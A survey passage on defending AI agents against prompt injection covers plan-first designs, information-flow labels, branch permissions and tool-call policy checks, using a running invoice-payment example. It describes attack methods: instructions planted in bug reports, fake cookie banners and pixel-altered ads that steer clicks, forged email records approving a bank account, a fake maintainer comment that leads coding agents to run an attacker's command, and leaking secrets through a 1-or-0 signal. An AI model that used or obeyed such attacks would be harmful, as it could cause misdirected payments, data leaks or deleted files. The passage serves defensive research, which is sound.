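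Some tasks need more than a few fixed fields. Hu and colleagues tested agents on 232 software bugs. When they blocked all communication from the quarantined model, the planner could not read the bug reports and fixed none of the bugs. An undefended agent fixed 61.2%. Their own design, which allows hints of up to 100 characters each, fixed 62.5% at about twice the cost.

The hints brought back some risk. Hu and colleagues used an automated search to find short hints that might get the acting agent to do harm, then planted an instruction in each bug report telling the reading agent to copy one out. In single-step tests, the reading agent complied every time. In full runs, malicious hints got past a detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all cases. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded,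 so chance played a large part. Even so, a single successful attack could delete a user's files.

Standard tests may understate how often agents have to change their plans. *AgentDyn* (2026) presents 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that take about seven steps on average. All of them require the agent to plan as it goes, and they include helpful instructions from third parties that it should follow. Agents whose defences relied on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks.

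### Writing every branch in advance

This approach seems least suited to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Such an agent looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and looks again, because it cannot know in advance where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it. It is hard to see how the agent could work if its planner isn't allowed to see the screen.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) argues that the details of a screen are unpredictable, but the situations an agent meets are mostly familiar, such as a cookie banner, a login page or a failed click. A planner can therefore write a program that covers all the situations it expects before the agent looks at anything. Foerster and colleagues call this single-shot planning. They built their version on CaMeL, an earlier Dual LLM system whose planner also writes the whole program first.

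If Harlow Paper posted its invoices on a web portal, part of the plan might be:

```
open the supplier's portal
if a cookie banner is visible:
    find its "reject" button and click it
if a list of invoices is visible:
    find the newest invoice's "download" button and click it
else:
    open the "billing" menu and look for the list again
```

While the program runs, a quarantined model that can interpret images describes the screen and supplies the coordinates of buttons. Another quarantined query checks whether the description meets the condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and ordinary code uses the result to pick a branch. Text on the screen can't add an action, because the planner finished writing the program before any model processed the screen.

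These programs are long, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used, but the fallbacks mattered. With three attempts at each of 60 tasks, the system completed 18% when its planner had no guidance on checking the screen before acting, and 58% when it had that guidance.

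Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in browsers, office software and other programs. They report that, with isolation, a frontier model kept up to 57% of its performance and a small model's performance improved by up to 19%. Both figures depend on giving the isolated agent several attempts.

The 57% is a share of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without isolation. Given five attempts at each, the isolated agent completed 62 of them. On the first attempt it completed only 31, or 28%. The model without isolation was limited to 15 steps per task, which held its overall score to 37.7%, well below the published 58.1%.

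The 19% is a relative gain for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model that scored 24.4% undefended and 29.0% when isolated and given three attempts. Those scores include 30 tasks that count as successes by default. Without them, the undefended model completed about 17.7% of tasks, apparently in one attempt, while the isolated version completed 15.0% in one attempt and 22.7% in three. A much stronger model also wrote the isolated version's plans. Given this help and the extra attempts, the gain is little evidence about the effect of isolation itself.

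Repeated attempts help less in an office than in a benchmark. Foerster and colleagues note that the best-of-several score is based on the assumption that something can pick out the attempt that worked. An attempt that fails halfway through a payment may also have already sent the money.

On one set of 60 tasks, the system scored between 65% and 68% with five attempts, whichever of three very different screen-reading models it used. The choice of planner made a much larger difference, so single-shot planning should improve as models get better at anticipating problems. It also uses relatively few tokens, 1.88 times as many as an undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step, as FIDES does, used 29.6 times as many.

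### Branch steering

A plan with 40 branches gives an attacker 40 decisions to influence. Suppose the office agent's plan includes the rule "if the page shows that the payment failed, pay again". A supplier who can place text on the page adds a false failure notice, and the agent pays twice. The notice contains no instruction, and the planner wrote both payments into the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, where false content leads the agent down a harmful branch that the plan already allowed.

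Their main demonstration used cookie banners, because almost every browsing plan includes a step to dismiss them. The researchers built an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. When the agent reached the step to locate the banner's button, the quarantined model returned the location of the advertisement's button, and the click took the agent to a site the attacker chose. In a subtler attack, they changed the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model returned the coordinates the attacker wanted, along with a plausible explanation.

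The researchers tried two defences that each added a second check. One compared the screenshot with the page's code, which detected simple advertisements but missed those whose code also imitated a cookie notice. The other had a different model check the answer. That model had trouble telling false cookie notices from real ones, and the pixel attack got past it even at a setting that produced many false alarms.

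Branch steering can reveal secrets as well as cause actions. Dongol gives an example in which the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer to a query that includes private notes. Neither number is confidential, so the message passes a check of its contents. But a hijacked model can base its answer on the notes, and the attacker then learns one fact about them from the number received.

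*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench to measure how common the problem is. The benchmark has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medication doses. Some attacks change a value in an authorized request, such as an amount, and others redirect an authorized action to a different site. Some tasks were run in several configurations, for a total of 199 attack cases.

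Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a plain Dual LLM agent. These rates cover the 74 cases that such agents could run, so they differ by about four cases. Fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection against attacks designed to work within the plan. However, the standard agent ran on UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone, and a stronger model might notice more of the deceptions.

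### COBRA: limits on each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues also propose a defence, COBRA, which limits what each branch of a program can do. The planner writes the branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. Ordinary code extracts the branches, and the planner then limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform there, and which values it may send. If the task needs a sensitive value that neither the request nor an authorized source can supply, COBRA asks the user before the run begins.

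During the run, the quarantined model still reports what is on the screen, and its reports can select a branch. Code then loads that branch's limits, adds those of any branch that encloses it, and drops them when the branch ends. COBRA enforces the limits on outgoing web requests and tool calls rather than on clicks, because the same click might open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer. If a branch permits a payment of $40, COBRA blocks a request for $80 no matter what the screen displayed.

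COBRA blocked all 199 attacks. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded. On legitimate tasks, COBRA retained 97% of the plain Dual LLM agent's success rate, and it wrongly blocked actions in four of 138 runs.

The perfect score partly reflects how the benchmark defines success. An attack succeeds if its harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment, which are the limits COBRA is designed to enforce. The false failure notice could still cause harm by prompting a second payment. That payment has the right payee and amount, so COBRA would allow it unless the plan also required the bank's own records to confirm the failure.

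The 97% figure is also relative to an agent that plans without reading the untrusted data, so it leaves out the performance lost by planning that way. A comparison with ordinary agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with additional tools, gives a better idea of the total loss. Every agent had up to five attempts per task.

| Model | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner) | 23.5% | 36.8% |
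| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

When the same model filled both roles, COBRA completed about a quarter fewer tasks than the ordinary agent with Claude and about 40% fewer with Kimi. The small model did better only when GPT-5 planned for it. Zingrillo and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance by having the planner write five plans and merge them into one program with more fallbacks. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 and the cost of planning from $0.33 to $0.59 per task.

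COBRA's protection also depends on having a description of each website's operations. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. On WASP, a separate set of 21 attacks on browsing agents, COBRA without descriptions blocked the five attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on a software issue, but the attack tried to add an access key to a code repository on the same site. With approved descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19. The other two attacks changed only the meaning of a free-text message, and rules about destinations or fields can't check meaning.

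Few websites publish such descriptions. The researchers wrote a program that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one test and 18 of 26 in another. A person still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes.

Even a complete description covers only what the agent's requests contain. If an online shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total, COBRA cannot enforce a spending limit on the request. The quarantined model then has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement may display a different one.

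## Labelling data and checking where it flows

Variable passing hides every tool result from the planner, whether it is a stranger's email or the company's own records. It also doesn't check where a value came from before the software puts it into a payment. Information-flow control addresses both problems by labelling each piece of data with who may receive it and how much to trust it. The software updates the labels as the agent combines data, and checks them before each action.

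### How labels combine

The approach began in military computing. In the early 1970s, Bell and LaPadula wrote rules for classified files that bar a program from reading data above its clearance or writing to a file below it. Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity, so a program responsible for reliable data may not read less reliable data. Denning's 1976 model covers any set of labels that forms a lattice, where any two labels have a single least strict label that is at least as strict as both. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces current work on agents back to this model.

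For an agent, a label can be a pair $(R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of people who may read the data and $t$ is either trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines data labelled $(R_1, t_1)$ with data labelled $(R_2, t_2)$, the result gets the label

$$(R_1 \cap R_2,\ \min(t_1, t_2))$$

where untrusted counts as lower than trusted. People may read the result only if they may read both inputs, and the result is trusted only if both inputs are.

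Papers differ in which way they order labels, but the choice doesn't affect what an agent may do. Costa and colleagues put public, trusted data at the bottom of the lattice, so combining labels moves up, an operation called a join. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) puts the strictest label at the bottom, so combining labels moves down, an operation called a meet. *SPA* (2026) uses a join for confidentiality and a meet for integrity.

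Suppose an agent reads a trusted payroll file that only Ann and Bob may read, then an untrusted web page that anyone may read. Its label is now ({Ann, Bob}, untrusted). Suppose also that the agent may make a payment only if its label is trusted, and may email only the readers listed in its label.

| What the agent has read | Email to Bob | Email to Carol | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
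| Web page | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Both | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The email to Bob is allowed even if an instruction on the web page prompted it. A rule about who may read data therefore doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits the damage. The page's author could get the agent to send Bob a misleading message, but not to send Carol the payroll.

A looser rule would allow an email if either the recipient is allowed to read the data or the agent's label is trusted. The agent could then send Carol the payroll before it read the web page, but not afterwards. Costa and colleagues reason that when an agent has read only trusted data, the user presumably intended it to send the data to someone outside the list of readers.

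### How FIDES labels messages and checks calls

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built on the variable-passing algorithm, keeps one label for everything in the planner's context. The user's request is normally public and trusted, so the context starts with the least strict label. When a tool returns a result, FIDES shows the planner any field whose label would leave the context's label unchanged and stores the others in variables.

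For example, mail servers can verify a sender's address, so when the office agent searches the mailbox, the software can label the address trusted and the body untrusted. The planner then sees the address and a variable name that stands for the body. The trusted label means only that the address is genuine, and the sender may still be dishonest.

Before each tool call, code checks the label of the planner's decision to make the call and, separately, the label of each argument. A rule for sending messages can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. The office agent's rule for payments would require a trusted account. If the planner mistakenly took the account from the quarantined model's reading of the email, that value would carry the email's untrusted label, and FIDES would refuse the payment. FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model read, because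 there is no precise way to track which parts influenced the output.

The same caution would block the legitimate payment. The invoice number comes from the email, so it is untrusted. The database lookup uses that number, so FIDES also labels the resulting record untrusted and blocks payment to the account on file. The label is accurate because the email's sender chose which record the agent looked up.

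Someone therefore has to allow an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and declassification releases selected confidential data. The office's developer could endorse the invoice number once code has confirmed that it belongs to a Harlow Paper invoice. Telling Harlow Paper when to expect payment would require declassification, because the payment date comes from the confidential accounts database.

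FIDES supports exceptions by including the data's type in its label. A rule can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while rejecting an untrusted string. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, limits exceptions by making each release of confidential data valid only once, for one exact message to one destination.

Labels can also relax the separation between the planner and the quarantined model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model keep its tools after reading untrusted data, and the label check blocks only the calls that such data is not allowed to influence.

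FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. Let $g$ be the combined effect on stored data of the steps the agent took, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two versions of the data agree on everything public. Costa and colleagues show that label checks can enforce

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

This property, called explicit secrecy, means that the same steps produce the same public results whatever the secrets are. It does not cover secrets that influence which steps the agent takes, as in Dongol's example of the agent that sends an attacker a 1 or a 0.

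*SPA* reduces this gap by checking a whole plan before the agent runs it. Steps inside a loop take on the label of the data that controls the loop, so a public action that depends on secret data counts as secret. Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce full noninterference because it would essentially forbid the agent from taking any action with public effects after reading anything confidential.

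### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's legitimate tasks and 36 attack goals. AgentDojo does not include labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers of a real agent have no list of attacks to work from, so they must work out in advance which fields an attacker could write to.

With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack broke the policy in either system, though injected text could still have an effect. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. They discounted such cases when, for example, the policy had blocked the call, the policy permitted the message, or the injection altered text without changing the agent's actions.

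Since the checks stopped the attacks even with a basic planner, the main benefit of FIDES's extra machinery is that the agent can still complete more legitimate tasks:

| GPT-4o planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

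Averaged across the four groups, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, about 8 percentage points more than the basic planner under the same enforcement. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the difference was 16 points. But the basic GPT-4o planner completed 84% with no checks, so FIDES recovers only some of the tasks lost to enforcement.

Hiding data also reduces task completion more with some models than with others. With policy checks off, FIDES's completion rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than the basic planner's when both used o1, and 23.7 points lower when both used GPT-4o. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model when it should have.

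FIDES did worse than the checked basic planner on travel tasks. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so the checks reduced the basic planner's performance only a little. In banking, many failures were intentional, because the policy classified the files that the agent had to follow as untrusted.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The planner judged a transaction suspicious from its amount, without opening the untrusted description. Its context therefore stayed trusted, so it could change the password and complete the task. However, the amount was labelled as trusted even though anyone who sends the user money can choose it.

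The tested version did not restrict the types of the quarantined model's answers, so the results do not show how well type-based exceptions work. Microsoft released FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents, in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation describes FIDES as experimental.

### Labels that only become stricter

The main objection to labels is that combining data can only make them more restrictive. Only people allowed to read every source may read the result, and a single untrusted item makes the whole result untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the outcome label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

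Kravchenko and colleagues calculate that with $|U|$ possible readers and $|T|$ levels of trust, the label can tighten at most $|U| + |T| - 1$ times. For three people and two levels of trust, that is four times, after which nobody may read the agent's output and the agent may not take any action that requires trust. They also prove that further reading cannot loosen the label. If the office agent's planner opens one supplier's email, it can't make payments for the rest of the session, no matter how many trusted records it reads afterwards.

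More precise tracking could help. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then has the model answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer takes only their labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much information flows from each part of the context to the output, and tests a design in which another model uses this estimate to allow or deny an action. This design can allow more actions, but their safety then depends on an estimate and a model's judgement.

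### Prudentia: planning around the policy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes most of FIDES's creators, argues that standard comparisons are unfair to labelled agents. Benchmarks let an undefended agent carry out every tool call, whereas real coding assistants ask the user to approve many of them. Labels can reduce approval requests because the agent needs approval only for calls that fail a check.

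They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ human decisions per task:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \tau_i \text{ completes task } i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $\tau_i$ is the sequence of calls the agent made on task $i$, and $v(\tau_i)$ is the number of those calls that broke the policy. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without human help.

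The Prudentia agent extends FIDES by showing the planner the label of its own context and the policy's rule for each tool. Before opening an untrusted variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then either open the variable and accept the stricter label, or ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps its context trusted.

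Suppose the user asks the agent to work through ten items in an emailed to-do list, each requiring a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the planner opens the email without endorsement, but makes only one decision if they endorse the email. However, if an attacker has planted an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the user approves that item too by endorsing the email. The agent can open an email without asking when it only has to display the contents, because no later call needs a trusted context.

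Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because the right decision depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia prompts the user to approve each release of private data instead of removing its protection altogether.

Prudentia did much better than the alternatives on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The number of decisions is the total across all completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed without help | Completed with unlimited help | Human decisions |
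|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed slightly more tasks without help than the basic agent did with unlimited help. With GPT-4o, however, it completed 42.5% of tasks without help, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed about three times as many human decisions. The approach works only if the model can plan around the rules.

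Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, the benchmark for browsing agents. It blocked every attack without asking for help, and it completed at least as many tasks as a basic agent with each of four models. The tasks suited this design because they involved only commenting or voting on a post, and the planner never had to read what other users had written.

Because of its extra planning, Prudentia cost about twice as much per task as FIDES in the GPT-4o tests, and four to ten times as much as the basic labelled agent. The researchers had not tried to reduce this cost. They assume that people approve legitimate calls and reject malicious ones, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

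### APPA: temporary branches and single-call exceptions

Kravchenko and colleagues have the enforcement software supply the remedies. When APPA refuses a call, it lists the permitted ways to make the call possible, and the agent or a person can choose one.

APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it works out what the agent's label would be afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads and sends data in one step, such as one that emails a confidential ledger to a lawyer. Checking only the agent's current label would allow the email, because the agent has not yet read the ledger. APPA combines the ledger's label with the agent's label before the tool runs, and blocks the email if the lawyer is not a permitted reader. When the tool returns its result, APPA checks the actual data before adding it to the agent's context.

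An agent that needs to read something risky can start a child branch, a temporary copy of itself with the same history and label. If the office agent has to open an email, for example, the child reads it, becomes untrusted, and enters the document type and invoice number on a form that the parent fixed in advance. APPA checks the format, passes the form to the parent and discards everything else the child read. This achieves much the same result as permanently splitting the agent into a reader and an actor, but the split happens only when a task requires it.

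The child has to start with its parent's label. Otherwise, an agent that had read the payroll could pass that data to a child with a clean label, and the child could send it to anyone. Discarding the child does not undo actions it has taken, such as sending an email. The form can still contain a false invoice number. The parent stays trusted only if the developer has decided that data in this format counts as trusted, which is another endorsement.

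For other blocked calls, APPA can seek approval from a fixed rule, a person or another model. The developer limits in advance what each may approve. Approval allows that exact call once and doesn't change any labels.

When nobody has labelled a tool yet, APPA records its output as unknown and lets the agent continue until a call depends on the missing label. If no approved procedure can supply that label, APPA blocks the call.

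The evaluation covered 6,600 episodes with three models, and 1,320 of those episodes used APPA's protection. No attack succeeded in the protected episodes, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in them, depending on the test suite, the model and the system prompt. Half of the episodes used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data.

| Test suite | Tasks completed with APPA | Tasks completed without enforcement | Successful attacks without enforcement |
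|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64–77% | 83–98% | 12–67% |
| Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 88–93% | 30–38% |

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows, specifically to exercise APPA's features. Other developers wrote AgentThreatBench, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies APPA enforced on it. The larger loss of utility on AgentThreatBench is probably a better guide to how APPA would perform on unfamiliar work, although some of that loss comes from strict scoring. Three memory tasks failed almost every time because correct answers lacked the exact phrase the scorer required.

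No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes, which would put the true success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence if the episodes were independent. But they repeat only 44 task designs, and none of the attackers adapted to APPA, so the result supports a much weaker conclusion.

The paper also compares APPA with FIDES. On Bench-Corp, between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded against FIDES. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies too, and left out several restrictions that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and a limit of one release, so the gap reflects the policies more than the systems.

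Removing parts of APPA while leaving the policy unchanged is a better test of its design. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, the full system completed 88% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35% when the agent could not act on the suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in any version. This is good evidence that the remedies recover useful work that strict labels would otherwise block.

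### False data placed among trusted fields

Kravchenko and colleagues chose not to use AgentDojo, partly because current models resist its attacks without added defences. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 undefended runs. But a model that ignores instructions from an untrusted source can still treat data from that source as true.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study attacks in which a model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data. Let $I$ be the agent's instructions, $D_T$ its trusted data, $D_U$ its untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text. The attack works if

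$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

where $\Vert$ means that one piece of text is embedded in another. The attacker can write only to the untrusted part, but the model responds as if the text were in the trusted part.

Suppose Harlow Paper's email contains text formatted like the end of one email record and the start of another. The second record appears to come from the office's finance director and approves a new bank account. The mailbox software correctly stores the text as the body of one email, but the model may read it as two emails.

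A conventional program would make this mistake only if the attacker reproduced the separators exactly, but Choi and colleagues found that models are less strict. With GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time using quotation marks that the software had marked as ordinary text, and 38.8% of the time using dollar signs.

They also demonstrated attacks on real products. In one, a comment on a GitHub issue contained text made to look like a second comment, in which the project's maintainer recommended a command. When a user asked for the maintainer's fix, this could trick Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI into running the attacker's command. All three asked the user for approval first, but they presented the command as the maintainer's advice, so the user was likely to approve it.

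In a modified version of AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, ordinary injected instructions succeeded against an undefended agent only 0.2% of the time, while false data succeeded 49.1% of the time. A Dual LLM design without label checks reduced the success rate of false data only to 25%, because the quarantined model still extracted false values.

Labels can stop the attack if they apply to individual fields. A single label for the whole email would either mark the body as trusted or prevent the agent from relying on the real sender's address. With separate labels, everything in the body remains untrusted, including the fake email from the finance director. If the quarantined model reports that the director approved the account, its answer is also untrusted, so a rule that requires a trusted account blocks the payment.

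Every step has to preserve the labels. CaMeL, the Dual LLM system that Foerster and colleagues built on, can also track labels, but when Choi and colleagues tested it with 108 attacks, 23.1% succeeded against its normal mode. They traced this to a bug that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted values. None of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how data influences decisions, but the agent completed only 36.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% for an undefended agent. Choi and colleagues did not test FIDES, Prudentia or APPA.

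A simpler defence adds random characters to the names of trusted fields so that an attacker cannot imitate them. It preserved most of the agent's utility, at 83.3%, but 28.7% of the attacks still succeeded. Many of the successful attacks added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction, and the agent included it in a total without checking the field names.

### Enforcement inside databases

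Databases hold much of the data an agent handles, and they can track where that data came from more exactly than software that has to treat a model as a black box. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that databases enforce rules about how data flows as well as who may access it. Ordinary access control can let an agent read a table of patients, for example, but cannot require every published average to cover at least three people.

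Their method uses provenance, a record of which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. If a result combines row $a_1$ with either $b_1$ or $b_2$, its provenance is $a_1 b_1 + a_1 b_2$. Multiplication means the query joined rows, and addition means it merged alternatives. A database may rearrange the query for speed and compute $a_1(b_1 + b_2)$ instead. Summers and colleagues always expand the expression first, so that the rule gives the same answer either way.

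In the notation of *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), a rule for the office agent might look like this:

```
SOURCE Suppliers SINK Payments
CONSTRAINT Payments.supplier = Suppliers.id
       AND Payments.account  = Suppliers.account
```

Before adding a payment, the database would check that the account number matches the supplier record that the payment's data came from. It would also have to reject any payment that contains no data from a supplier record, because otherwise the agent could type in an account number itself.

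Recording full provenance can make a query more than 10,000 times slower, according to *Agentic Data Environments*. Summers and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the query so that it checks the rule as it runs. *Data Flow Control* (2026) reports that a later version of this method added almost no time on five major database systems, and that some queries ran faster.

Summers and colleagues also suggest a rule against prompt injection. Each row has a field that records whether someone or something has checked it for malicious text, and the database withholds any result that depends on an unchecked row. This guarantees that unchecked text never reaches the agent through a query, but the check may still miss some attacks. The agent also cannot use new supplier records until they pass the check.

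A database cannot track data after returning it in a result. *Environment Steering* (2026) notes that this kind of control was designed for single queries and does not natively cover an agent's sequence of steps, a model's transformation of data, or tools with outside effects. If the office agent reads a supplier's account number from the database and types it into a separate payment program, the database cannot check how the number is used. The software running the agent has to carry the number's label from the database to the payment program.

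## Limiting each agent's credentials, data access and tool calls

Permissions limit what an agent can do regardless of what text it has read, so they work without a record of where each value came from. A payment program that receives an account number without its source label can still refuse the payment if the agent has no permission to pay that account. These permissions are hard to write because they have to block a payment to the wrong account and allow one to the right account, even though the user's request doesn't say which account is right.

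### The payment rule at five layers

The office can restrict the agent's identity, the data it may read, the tools it may call, the arguments it may pass and the lifetime of its credential. For the request to pay Harlow Paper's latest invoice, the rule at each layer might be:

| Layer | Rule | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own login, which works only for the mailbox, accounts database and payment system | Any payment the system accepts from that login |
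| Rows and columns | It may read only Harlow Paper's unpaid invoices, amounts and bank account | Payment to an account taken from the email |
| Tools | It may search mail, look up an invoice and make a payment | Payment to any account |
| Arguments | The account and amount must match the record for the invoice being paid | Payment of the wrong Harlow Paper invoice |
| Lifetime | The payment permission expires after ten minutes | Any bad payment within those ten minutes |

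An agent that uses an employee's login can do whatever the employee can, so it needs its own identity. Services often attach permissions to an identity through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. The service gives the program a token with one or more scopes, such as "list contacts" or "make transfers". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation rather than the particular operation a task calls for. For example, a bank's server cannot distinguish the transfer the employee wanted from any other transfer made with the same token.

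Limits on rows and columns mainly protect confidentiality. If the database returns only Harlow Paper's rows, the agent can't send Harlow Paper another supplier's bank details or confuse the two suppliers' accounts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to the output of any tool, with sensitive fields redacted before they reach the model. Neither measure affects an account number that arrives by email.

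A list of permitted tools can keep the agent from deleting files or changing passwords, but it has to include the payment tool, so it can't stop a payment to the injected account number. Of the rules in the table, only the one on arguments stops that payment.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measures how much such checks add by counting how many of 33 attack variants each check would let through. All 33 had worked in the paper's test environment.

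| Check | Attack variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 |

The simple checks miss arguments written in an unexpected form, such as a list of recipients instead of a single recipient. The variants came from the researchers' own collection, so the proportions would differ elsewhere, but the gap between 18 and 6 suggests that careful programming matters as much as the choice of layer. In one test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B attempted the attacker's call in 84% of attack episodes, and the strictest check allowed it in 7.7%.

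A short-lived credential limits how long a hijacked agent can do damage. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as separate from authorizing each call correctly, since a permission can remain in force long after its last proper use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes leases, permissions that expire on their own, and a measure called authority-time, the elevated authority an agent holds multiplied by how long it holds it. An agent that can make payments for ten minutes has one forty-eighth of the authority-time of one that can make them for eight hours. A lease would not help much with the Harlow Paper email, because the agent reads it in the same few minutes that it needs permission to pay.

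### Progent's rules for calls and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet a condition. In simplified notation, the office agent's policy might be:

```
allow search_mail   when sender = "billing@harlowpaper.example"
allow find_invoice  when supplier = "Harlow Paper"
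allow pay           when account = "20481177" and amount = 640
```

For each tool call, Progent finds the rules for that tool and checks any "forbid" rules first. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. It then sends the agent an error message with an explanation of the refusal and a request to continue the user's task by other means. No model takes part in the check, so injected text can't change how the rules are applied.

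The third rule contains an account and an amount that weren't in the request. Progent therefore has a language model write an initial policy from the request and propose updates as the agent learns more. Without seeing the tool's result, the model first decides whether a tool call might require an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

By then an attacker may have influenced the proposal. To limit the damage, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Let $C(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The solver checks whether the new policy $P'$ satisfies

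$$C(P') \subseteq C(P)$$

An update that only narrows the set of allowed calls takes effect immediately. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. The set can therefore only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Suppose the initial policy lets the office agent pay any account. After the database lookup, the model narrows the rule to the account on file. If the email then leads the model to add a second account, the solver reports an expansion, and a reviewer can reject it. But if the agent reads the email first and the model takes the account from there, restricting payments to the attacker's account is also a narrowing, so it takes effect without review. The solver cannot check whether the account is correct, only whether the policy has expanded.

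On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. The test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every policy expansion, so monotonic confinement offered no protection. The low rate is therefore evidence that the model wrote good policies for these attacks. Using the initial policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5%, and human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so few updates needed review.

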